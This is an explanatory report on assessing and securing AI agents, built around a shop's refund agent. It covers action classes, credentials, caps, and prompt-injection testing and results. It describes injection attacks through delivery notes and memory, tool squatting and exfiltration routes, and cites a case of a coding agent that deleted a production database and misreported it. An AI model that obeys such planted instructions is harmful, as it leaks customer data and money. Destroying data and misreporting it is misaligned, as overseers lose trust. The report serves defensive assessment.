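The draft gives a preliminary list of 52 candidate use cases, from mortgage origination to insurance claims, but an online shop's refunds are not on it. Only the format of a domain can be standard, according to Hsu and colleagues, so each organisation will have to write its own domain.

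Richard and colleagues point out that the comparison with driving is limited. Engineers can describe a car's domain fairly completely by weather, road class and speed, but a military setting is hard to describe this way and contains an enemy. The shop's position is somewhere in between. It too may face deliberate deception, since a fraudster may well word a trade claim to look like a consumer's. The shop should therefore include disguised requests when it tests whether the agent notices the edge of its domain.

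### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes by how hard they are to undo and how serious their consequences are. A Profile must state both a permitted set and a prohibited set. The last column shows how the shop might assign each class.

| Class | Example | How reversible | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable | Permitted |
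| A2 Analyse | Reconcile figures | Not applicable | Permitted |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully | Permitted |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully | Permitted |
| A5 Write internally | Add case notes | Reversible | Only notes in its own memory |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly | Prohibited |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Only replies to the customer who wrote |
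| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly | Prohibited |
| A9 Move funds | Execute a payment | Irreversible | Only refunds to the card that paid |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Prohibited |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases risk | Prohibited |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Increases the agent's reach | Prohibited |

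The classes are useful for a first comparison, but each covers a wide range of actions. A £38 refund and a bank's largest wire transfer both fall into A9, so only the limits on amounts, which the draft treats as controls, can distinguish them.

A more serious problem is that a dangerous action can fall into a harmless-looking class. In the earlier calculation of losses, the most expensive mistake was to give the agent a key that could change customers' bank details. The draft rates A5 actions as reversible and gives updates to customer records as an example, so a change of bank details could easily pass as A5. Richard and colleagues show the same problem with two reassignments of military units, one that moves a maintenance team and one that removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force commits to action. A tester who treated both as "reassign a unit" might sample only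 the harmless one. The shop should therefore prohibit changes to bank details by name, whatever class they belong to.

### Six layers of controls

The control envelope is everything around the agent that constrains it. The draft names 55 controls in six layers, and a deployment uses some of them.

Controls in the model layer might require the agent to write out a plan before acting or to flag any irreversible step. The tool layer includes narrow credentials and transaction caps. The harness layer includes approval gates, logs and ways to interrupt a task. The environment layer separates the agent from other systems, limits which network addresses it can reach and allows rollback.

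The other two layers apply only to some systems. The inter-agent layer limits what agents can delegate to one another and how far a failure can spread. The control-plane layer governs platforms that host many agents, for example by keeping a register of approved tools.

Assessors test the layers together because each catches different failures. The refund agent might ignore an instruction to check for duplicate payments, but the cap in the harness would still limit the loss.

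The draft records the controls an organisation has chosen and provides for testing whether they exist, but it does not specify how much control is enough. A shop with poor controls could therefore obtain an accurate Profile, and its management or a regulator would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

### The refund agent's claim in full

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment as

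*S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)*

*D* is the deployment and *S(D)* is its scope. *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the operational design domain, *A⁺* the set of permitted action classes, *A⁻* the set of prohibited classes, and *C* the control envelope. The refund agent might have the following scope.

| Part | What the shop claims | An observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | T3. The agent handles refunds alone and passes those over £50, or any it is unsure about, to an employee. | The agent passes on a £120 refund, and nobody picks it up. |
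| *O* | Refund requests in English from UK consumers, for card orders from the last 90 days. The agent uses order records, messages, attachments and its own memory. Without an employee's approval, an error on one order costs at most £50. | A trade customer claims £40 for a broken kettle, and the agent pays. |
| *A⁺* | A1, A2, A3 and A4; A5 for notes in memory; A7 for replies to the customer who wrote; A9 for refunds to the card that paid. | The key for reading orders can also delete them. |
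| *A⁻* | A6, A8, A10, A11 and A12; any change to bank or card details; any payment to another account. | The payment key accepts a change to a customer's bank details. |
| *C* | A £50 limit per order without a named employee's approval; one automatic refund per customer each month; a payment key restricted to refunds; a freeze on any order whose payment status is unknown; a log of every tool call; no network access beyond the shop's own systems, the payment company and the model's host. | The written limit is £50, but the running harness allows £500. |

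Each customer can receive only one automatic refund because the £50 rule alone would have let through the ten injected payments of £49.

An assessor can disprove the entries for actions and controls without running the agent, by trying its keys or reading its settings. One observation is enough, even if the agent has never misused the access. The entries for the tier and the domain are harder to disprove because they concern behaviour that varies between runs. For example, it is unclear whether the agent is still "reliable" if it wrongly pays one trade customer in a thousand. The draft's worked examples require agents to detect the edge of their domain "above the mandatory threshold" but give no figure. Until the shop sets one, it could dismiss a wrong payment as an acceptable exception.

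The complete Profile adds four items to the scope:

*P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}*

*E* is the evidence, with the source of each entry marked as a measurement, a check of the settings, a document or a person's statement. *F* is the set of floors, the minimum results that the deployment must reach whatever its other scores. *V* covers how long the Profile is valid and which changes end it. *I* identifies the issuer, the deployment, the method and the version of the format, and includes the signatures. The formulas list what a Profile must contain. They aren't used for calculation, and they deliberately produce no overall score.

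### Autonomy and authority as separate scales

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, classifies agents by seven dimensions: function, breadth of role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, while authority is what its permissions let it do. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy because it finds its own way around the house, but low authority because it can only sense, move and clean.

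Separating autonomy from authority exposes a weakness in the Profile's tiers. T0 covers agents that can only read or suggest, so a program that searches customer records all night unprompted shares a tier with one that answers a single question. Hsu and colleagues mention "a fully autonomous read-only agent" when they discuss risk, but their tiers have no obvious place for it. On the Forum's scales, it would have high autonomy and low authority.

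The Forum's scales also have a weakness, because they have no defined steps between low and high. Two assessors could place the refund agent at different points, and the scheme would give them no way to tell who was right. Under the Profile, they could at least debate whether the agent meets the definition of T3.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a later playbook with the same main title, turns the ideas into a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Its seven sections run from the agent's identity to the sign-offs, and one sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. These categories suit the shop's main rule well, since refunds up to £50 are permitted and larger ones are conditional on approval. The Agent Reliability Profile has to split the same rule between *A⁺* and *C*. The Forum's form also records what the agent remembers between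 sessions and for how long, and its risk assessment covers prompt injection and data theft through tools.

The form has no common autonomy tiers or action classes, so two companies could fill it in correctly and still give answers that are hard to compare. A shop with one agent might find the form more practical than the Agent Reliability Profile. A bank comparing agents from ten suppliers would get more from the Profile's standard codes, if the suppliers applied them consistently.

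### Agents that can do more together

Suppose the shop splits the work among three agents. One reads orders, one prepares payments and one submits them. No single agent can both find an order and refund it, but together they can. Hsu and colleagues would give the group a composite Profile. Its domain would combine the three agents' domains and include the messages the agents send each other, and the assessor would test the group as a whole.

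The World Economic Forum adds a rule that when one agent calls another, the second may use only the permissions that both hold. An attacker who took over the order reader could not make payments through the payment agent, because the reader has no right to pay. Applied strictly, the rule would also block a legitimate request from the reader unless the shop gave it payment rights, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the work. The rule also seems to cover only direct calls. The reader could leave a false note in a shared memory, and the payment agent might act on it later without any call.

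Groups of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. A returns agent might credit a customer £45 for a cracked kettle while the refund agent sends back the £38 price. Each payment is within its agent's limit, but the customer receives £83. Richard and colleagues note that such faults appear only when the outputs are combined, so testing each agent separately will miss them.

Testing the whole group of agents helps, but small effects can be hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The shop would have to repeat its tests many times to tell whether a change to the group had made double payments less common.

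### Platforms where staff keep creating agents

Some organisations cannot realistically keep a fixed list of agents. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. At the payments company Stripe, teams keep creating and changing agents on a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools.

A single Profile for such a platform would be too broad to mean much, while separate Profiles for every agent would miss faults the agents share, such as a credential template that grants too much access. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets upper limits for every agent on the platform. Under it, no session may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a specified check, or reach data outside its authorised context. The software must make prohibited actions unavailable,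 because a written policy against them is not enough.

To qualify, a platform needs six properties, which are also what the assessor tests:

- a limit on autonomy, enforced in software
- a closed register of tools, with versions and rules for admission
- a permanent record of what each session could actually do
- technical separation of data
- version control for the platform's components
- a map of which agents each change affects

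Each agent built on the platform then has an ordinary Profile, with an added entry that names the platform's Profile and brings the platform's controls into the agent's control envelope. If a single session exceeds the ceiling, the platform's claim is false and every Profile that depends on it becomes void. This rule is strict but reasonable, because the same flaw may let all the other agents exceed the ceiling too. However, one defect could suspend thousands of agents at once, and Hsu and colleagues describe large-scale adversarial testing of such agents as an unsolved problem. Even a sound platform claim covers only containment, so an agent could stay within every limit and still do its job badly.

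The World Economic Forum would let employees experiment more freely. Its playbook requires a formal profile for an employee-built agent only once the agent interacts with company systems, works across teams or takes actions with significant consequences. This saves paperwork, but somebody has to notice when an agent meets one of those conditions. A platform that records every agent's settings could instead produce a basic Profile for each one almost automatically.

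### What the shop would have to add

The Agent Reliability Profile has not yet been tried in practice. The first planned test is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, and Hsu and colleagues expect disagreement over the current tables. In a July letter, MLCommons urged regulators to adopt shared conventions with the same four parts, but the letter came from its own working group on financial services and is not independent support.

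The largest gap for the shop is security. The draft excludes the adequacy of cybersecurity from its scope, along with fairness, explainability, data governance and legal compliance. A footnote to the action classes also excludes data leakage and theft. The proposed tests do include hostile inputs and hidden instructions, so a Profile might contain useful evidence about attacks, but it would contain no claim that the agent's defences were good enough.

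Suppose a customer's delivery note contains a hidden instruction to include another customer's address in the reply. The agent looks up the address, which is reading (A1), and sends it to the customer who wrote, which is a permitted reply (A7). The payment limits don't apply because no money moves. The agent could therefore send the address to a stranger even if every entry in the refund agent's claim were true.

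The shop could close this gap by adding a rule that replies contain only the data of the customer who wrote. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally describes an agent's limits as including permissions, subject areas, regulatory constraints and safety properties that must hold in every run. The rule would fit among the safety properties, but including it in the claim does not stop the agent from breaking it. The shop also needs criteria for what the agent's keys let it access and how often it follows hidden instructions.

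## Security: identity, permissions and containment

An assessor can test what the refund agent's keys allow without running the model. She uses the key for reading orders to send the database a delete command, then checks whether the command fails. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a short questionnaire for security staff, classes tightly scoped access as a deterministic control, meaning one that always treats the same request the same way. One attempt is therefore usually enough, whereas measuring how often a model obeys hidden instructions takes many trials.

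The questionnaire asks in one question whether the agent has its own identity and well-scoped credentials. A shop whose agent has its own account with access to everything could not answer that with a plain yes or no. Google offers the form as a way to start conversations, and it requires no evidence. An assessment needs separate criteria, which might look like this for the refund agent:

| Requirement | Check | Evidence | Typical failure |
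|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has an identity that no person or other agent shares. | Suspend the identity and see what else stops working. | Register of agents; the payment company's list of keys | The agent logs in as an employee. |
| Each credential covers one job and soon expires. | Try a copy from another machine, then try the original after its expiry. | Responses from each service; a search of files and logs for keys | A permanent key sits in a settings file. |
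| Each request identifies the customer for whom the agent acts. | While acting for one customer, request another's order. | The database's refusal; the recorded grant of authority | The database checks only the agent's own rights. |
| Each tool can do only what the task needs. | Try forbidden operations directly with the tool's key. | Responses from each service; the list of permissions | The payment key can change bank details. |
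| The test copy cannot reach live systems. | Try to open the live database from the test copy. | Network records; the keys stored in the test copy | The test copy contains a live payment key. |
| The agent's environment can send data only to listed addresses. | Send a dummy record elsewhere by several routes. | Records from the firewall and the receiving server | The firewall stops web traffic but lets email out. |
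| Software outside the model limits the value and speed of refunds. | Send requests above each limit, some of them simultaneously. | The payment company's records | The limit exists only in the model's instructions. |
| The agent loads only reviewed versions of tools and skills. | Offer it an altered version under the same name. | Inventory of components; review records | A supplier changes a tool after approval. |

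### An identity that belongs to the agent

Employees often give an agent their own password because it is the quickest way to give it access to a system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, warns that this leaves gaps in accountability. If the refund agent logs in to the payment company as Priya, who runs the evening shift, the unexplained £900 refund appears under her name. She can't show that she didn't make it, and the shop can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers.

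NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the person or system operating it. In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend a register of trusted agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register, and the organisation should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. An assessor can present an unregistered key to check that the system refuses it, and can compare the register with the running agents herself.

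An agent on an employee's own computer is harder to separate from its user because it often runs under her account and can open whatever she can. NIST expects such arrangements to persist and suggests using a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach.

None of this covers agents that belong to customers. If a customer gives her shopping assistant her password for the shop's website, the shop sees an ordinary login. According to NIST, work on credentials that would link such an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

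### Credentials of little use to a thief

Many services give developers a static API key, which works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it. NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs, and that agents widen the risk by passing them across networks and tools.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving one program limited access to another, can already issue tokens that expire and that only one service will accept. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession links a token to a secret key held only by the harness. The harness signs each request with that key, and the receiving service checks the signature, so a thief who copies only the token from a log cannot use it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much finer permissions, such as one refund of up to £38 on one order.

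The assessor should also withdraw a permission during a conversation and see whether the agent's next call fails. This test would expose the fault in the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket example, where the agent kept relying on permission checks made at start-up.

A short-lived token can still allow a large theft. If a stolen token carries general refund rights for 15 minutes and the payment company accepts one £49 refund per second, the thief could take £44,100 before the token expires. NIST recommends short-lived credentials but gives no maximum lifetime, so the shop has to set one.

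An agent can also obtain credentials by asking for them. MCP, the common format for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent might use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information, but the shop should still test whether its harness blocks such a request.

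### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. The refund agent is clearly at risk of becoming one, because it takes requests from strangers and can do things they cannot.

Ann, a customer, asks an AI agent for the delivery address on order 2077, which belongs to Ben. She has no access to the order database, but the agent does. If the model requests the lookup, the database confirms that the agent may read orders and returns Ben's address. Every component has worked as designed, but none has checked whether Ann is allowed to see the address.

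Delegated authorisation adds that check. When Ann logs in, the shop's login service issues a token that names both Ann and the agent and covers only Ann's orders. The database then rejects any request the model makes for order 2077. This would also prevent the leak in which a hidden instruction on a delivery note makes the agent look up another customer's address. The harness must take Ann's identity from her login, because if the model fills in the customer's name from the conversation, Ann can get Ben's orders by claiming to be him.

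The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example from inside a company. An agent has broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the employee is not in the privileged IT group. The deletion would have failed if the agent had been limited to the employee's own permissions.

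This scheme suits refunds less well, because Ann has no right to pay herself from the shop's account and so cannot delegate one. The agent needs its own authority to make payments. A token can still restrict that authority to Ann's orders and the card used to pay for them. That restriction would not stop the injected payments of £49 on a customer's last ten orders, because all ten belong to the customer who sent the message.

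### One refund through two agents

Authority can also grow when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the shop has an order agent that talks to customers and a payment agent that sends refunds. Ann reports a cracked kettle on order 1042. The order agent's token lets it read Ann's orders and, for the next ten minutes, ask the payment agent for one refund of up to £38 on that order. The payment agent's authority then depends on how it receives the job.

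| How the job passes | What the payment agent can do | Whom the payment records can name |
|---|---|---|
| The order agent sends a message, and the payment agent uses its own permanent key. | Refund any order, up to the key's limit | The payment agent |
| The order agent hands over its own token, and the payment agent adds it to its permanent key. | All of the above, and read Ann's orders in the order agent's name | The payment agent or the order agent |
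| The login service exchanges the order agent's token for a new one, and the payment agent has no permanent key. | Refund order 1042, up to £38, within the original ten minutes | Ann, the order agent and the payment agent |

If the order agent sends a bare message, an attacker who controls it can have any order refunded by changing the order number, even if the agent had permission to request only one refund. Handing over the order agent's token makes matters worse, because the payment agent can then access order records it does not need and impersonate the order agent.

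The exchange prevents this growth. The login service must ensure that the new token permits only actions that the order agent's token already permits, and that it expires no later. Engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

The exchange also avoids a problem with the World Economic Forum's rule that an agent called by another may use only permissions that both hold. The order agent now has permission for one refund, but only the payment agent can issue it, because the payment company does not accept the order agent's token.

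The login service has to take the £38 from the order record. If it copies the amount from the model's request, the token will authorise whatever amount the request contains.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends forbidding agents from delegating without approval unless each grant has an expiry timer and the chain of grants is recorded. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification that would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says existing methods have problems when one agent creates a second that calls a third, and that NIST treats this as an open question.

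To check the shop's two agents, an assessor can follow one genuine refund from Ann's login to the payment company and compare the permissions at each step. The assessor then repeats the test with a different order number, with an amount of £39, and after eleven minutes. The assessor should also leave a refund request in any memory the agents share. The payment agent should not be able to act on that request, because a note in memory carries no token.

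### The least access that still does the job

Excess permissions are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble until someone uses them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Trying forbidden operations shows whether a key allows more than its written permissions, but those permissions may be too broad. To check this, the assessor can remove them one at a time in a test copy and run the shop's usual refund cases. If every case still works without a permission, the agent probably does not need it. The cases must include rare but legitimate ones, or the shop may remove a permission that the agent needs only twice a year.

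If the supplier offers only one broad type of key, the shop can keep that key inside a small program of its own that accepts only refund requests, and give the agent access only to the program. The assessor has to examine this program closely, since a flaw in it would expose the broad key.

Even tight permissions may not contain a resourceful agent. NIST warns that an agent might exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The assessor should therefore search the agent's environment for every credential it could reach, including any that an engineer left behind after a repair.

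### Separation and outgoing traffic

The usual mistake with a test copy is to include the live system's keys, which can let a simulated refund reach a real card. The assessor should check the copy for live keys before running anything, then try to reach the live database from inside it.

Once the agent is live, separating it from other systems limits how far an attacker can get after compromising it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. If the refund agent could edit its own logs, an attacker who took it over could erase evidence of the attack.

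Limits on outgoing traffic protect data that an attacker has already reached. To test them, the assessor runs an ordinary program inside the agent's environment that tries to send a made-up customer record to an outside server by web request, by email and by hiding it in a domain-name lookup. The assessor checks the outside server as well as the firewall, because a firewall cannot record traffic that bypasses it.

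Data can still leave through a permitted channel. The agent has to send replies to customers, so a network rule cannot stop it from putting the wrong address in one. Data can also leave through a tool on a supplier's server. Once the agent has sent the tool a customer record, the shop's firewall cannot control where the supplier sends that record next.

### Caps on value and speed

NIST's August post does not discuss transaction caps. Google comes closer with what it calls in-tool guardrails, policies that constrain what an agent's tools can do in a particular product. For the refund agent, caps matter at least as much as narrow keys, because they put a ceiling on the loss:

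*maximum loss = largest refund × refunds allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the agent.*

If the agent issues 20 refunds an hour with a limit of £50 each, a fault that starts at 6 p.m. and goes unnoticed until 8 a.m. could cost the shop £14,000. A daily cap of £1,000 would limit the loss to £1,000, or to £2,000 if the counter resets at midnight.

These figures hold only if the counter works. Two requests that arrive at the same moment may both pass because neither has yet changed the total. The counter may also return to zero when the harness restarts, or count one customer with three accounts as three. An assessor should try all three cases in the test copy and compare the counter with the payment company's records.

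Caps can also delay honest claims. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 300 claims in a day, most of those customers will have to wait for an employee. An attacker could cause the same delay by deliberately using up the day's allowance. The shop should therefore base its caps on its busiest genuine days and decide who may raise them.

### Vetting tools and skills from outside

A third-party tool can undermine the other controls because the agent passes data to it and reads what it returns. The Australian Signals Directorate describes "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. Agents are also more likely to choose a tool with a persuasive description, so the agencies want descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

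Their main remedy is a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly rechecks. They also refer buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that helps buyers quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects their agent.

Approval has to apply to the exact files that somebody reviewed. The harness can store a digital fingerprint of each file and load only files that match. An assessor tests this by changing one character in an approved skill. The method does not work for a tool on a supplier's server, because the shop can fingerprint the tool's description but not its code. The supplier could change that code after approval, so the shop should send such a tool as little data as possible.

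Even the best scanner in the AgentTrap experiment missed about one in eight malicious skills, so a skill that passes review should still run with narrow credentials and restricted network access.

### NIST's overlays and identity project

NIST has two projects that could eventually turn much of this into official criteria for agents, but neither has produced any yet. One is developing overlays, each of which adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to one kind of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. When the project took its present name on 20 October 2026, the page had only an outline of one overlay, for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants.

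In that outline, NIST (2026) put the agent overlay last in a series of five documents. It planned to publish the first two drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The October page has no mention of either draft, so the project appears to be running late.

In the outline's sample entry on least privilege, NIST tells organisations to identify the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need, but describes no test for finding that minimum. The outline also proposes existing controls on data theft, separate test environments and the origin of components, all of which would suit agents too. However, NIST assumes that the organisation already applies its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which would be difficult for a small organisation.

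The identity project began in February, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a practical demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST asked readers basic questions in the paper, such as how an organisation might identify an agent and how agents differ from other software. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk on 10 November about the project's next steps.

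The August post drew on those responses and announced a second one on principles for durable agent design, which Booth and three colleagues published on 27 October. The project also plans an online resource hub and formal publications. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the February paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project's scope for now excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the customer's shopping assistant would fall outside it.

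An assessor who needs guidance now could use the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), which reached version 1.0 in March, or test directly against the standards that NIST names.

### Harm with legitimate access

An agent can meet all eight criteria and still do harm with access it is supposed to have. If the request to the update agent had come from a malicious administrator with the right to delete firewall logs, delegated authorisation would have allowed it.

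The refund agent could fail in the same way. A fraudster sends a photograph of someone else's cracked kettle, and the agent refunds £38 to the fraudster's card. Or the model misreads the returns policy and, over a month, refunds £38 to each of 400 customers who are not entitled to it. The shop loses £15,200, although every payment has a valid token, a genuine order and an amount below the cap.

Attacks that use hidden instructions can also succeed within the limits. Even with automatic refunds limited to one per customer each month, each successful attack in the earlier calculation still cost the shop £49. Narrower keys would not reduce that loss, because the agent must be able to make a £49 refund to do its job.

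## Security: resistance to hostile instructions

Payment caps and access keys with narrow permissions limit what an attacker can steal through a hijacked refund agent. They don't change how often the agent obeys hidden instructions, which an assessor can measure only by attacking the running agent.

### Why data can turn into orders

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When a shop's website looks up a customer called Ann, it uses a database command that the programmer wrote in advance and sends the name separately. If Ann types a command into the name box, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name rather than running it.

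A language model has no separate input for data. The harness gives it everything as one text, and every part of that text can influence what the model writes next. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system lacks a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The harness can put markers around untrusted text, such as a delivery note, and developers train models to treat marked text as data. Trained models tend to respect the markers, but they can still sometimes follow instructions inside the marked text.

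The agent can't ignore every instruction in outside material. Customers write "please send the replacement to my work address" and expect the agent to do it. The agent therefore has to judge whose requests it should follow and for which actions, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

### What an attacker gains through an agent

Someone who tricks an agent can use its credentials, often from a distance and without the victim doing anything unusual, whereas tricking a chatbot without tools produces only text, usually on the attacker's own screen. CAISI's staff tested three attacks on agents, and all three frequently succeeded: running the attacker's program on the user's computer, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet that day. A chatbot could have helped to write the phishing emails, but the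 attacker would still have needed access to the victim's calendar and email account.

The effects of an attack on an agent may also outlast the conversation. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. At the shop, a customer might plant a note in the agent's memory that her claims need no checking.

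In an indirect prompt injection, hostile instructions reach an agent through material it reads rather than from its user. The victim may never find out about the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users mostly see only an agent's final reply, and that the logs of its tool calls are too long for people to inspect effectively. For example, a hijacked agent can email a file to a stranger and then give its user a good summary of the morning's messages.

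### Threat lists from NIST and OWASP

An assessor needs a way to check that the tests have not missed a whole category of attack. Hamin and colleagues' draft taxonomy for NIST sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It also has a new index of attacks on agents, which NIST says allows precise references, so a test report could cite a specific entry instead of using a general term such as "prompt injection".

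The 2025 edition, as summarised by the OECD, classifies attackers' goals by the property they want to compromise. A hidden instruction compromises integrity if it makes the refund agent pay out £49, privacy if it makes the agent reveal another customer's address, and availability if it leaves the agent unable to answer anybody.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks and links most of them to a real incident. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. The examples below about the shop are invented.

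| OWASP risk | What it might look like at the shop |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A delivery note turns the agent from checking one claim to paying ten. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | A vague request to "tidy up old items" leads an agent to delete valid order records with a tool it may use. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The order agent picks up the payment agent's key during a handover. |
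| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An altered parcel-tracking tool returns text that prompts further actions. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent that can run scripts runs one from an attachment. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A planted note exempts a customer from checks. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An impostor sends the payment agent a request in the order agent's name. |
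| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false fraud alert leads several agents to freeze every order. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An employee approves a £400 refund because the agent reports that it has checked the policy. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent invents a maintenance task and wipes a database. |

The entries overlap, and not all of them need an attacker. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is a coding assistant at the software company Replit that made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading reports about it. The list is a useful reminder of what to test, but it does not specify how skilled or persistent the attacker is. A supplier can therefore report testing against all ten risks without telling the shop how hard the testers tried to break the agent.

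### Knowledge, access, goal and number of tries

The same agent can score 1% or 80% depending on the attacker. A criterion therefore has to specify what the attacker knows, which text they can write, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success.

Dziemian and colleagues let attackers read the conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which tool call to trigger. They consider these conditions more favourable to attackers than real ones, and treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A customer attacking the refund agent also sees the conversation, and he can learn from each reply and write again, which the competition did not allow. The shop should therefore not assume that attacks on its agent would succeed less often than those in the competition.

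TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model rarely failed against attacks made directly in chat, but failed more often against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The shop should therefore list every route by which text from strangers can reach the agent, including attachments, file names and the results of outside tools.

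CAISI's staff tried five malicious tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate varied widely by task. The average gave equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's five largest files for ransom. The staff conclude that assessors should report each task separately, since a very damaging attack may matter most even if its success rate is low.

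How harmful the attacker's goal looks also affects the test result. A model may refuse to steal a password because theft is harmful, rather than because the instruction came from the wrong person. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave attackers goals that were harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In its example, a model that has just booked a tutoring session goes on to record somebody's vital signs. This is closer to the refund agent's problem than a test with stolen passwords, because a £49 refund looks like the agent's normal work.

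Buyers also need a definition of a successful attack that suits them. The competition generally counted an attack only if the agent also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because it concealed the action only about half the time. The higher figure is the relevant one for a shop, which loses £49 whether or not the agent hides what it did.

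An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as compromised in only 8.4% of attacked runs, one of the lower rates. Yet the share of useful work it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. For the shop, a similar drop would leave genuine customers waiting for refunds even when the attacks failed.

### What the hijacking tests found

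CAISI published its tests in January 2025, under its earlier name. It used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters a hostile instruction while performing a legitimate task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and chat workspace, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular deployment.

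The model is long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% still matters for assessment methods because the agent itself did not change between the two measurements. An assessor who relied only on the first would have approved an agent that a few determined people could usually hijack.

CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American models in its September 2025 evaluation. Attackers could more easily trick the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

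Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which the security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once.

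Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover all attempts, including weak ones by beginners, so they are a poor measure of what an expert could do. The number of scenarios with at least one working attack is more useful to an assessor. Participants found one in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, like the refund agent, were the easiest targets overall, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

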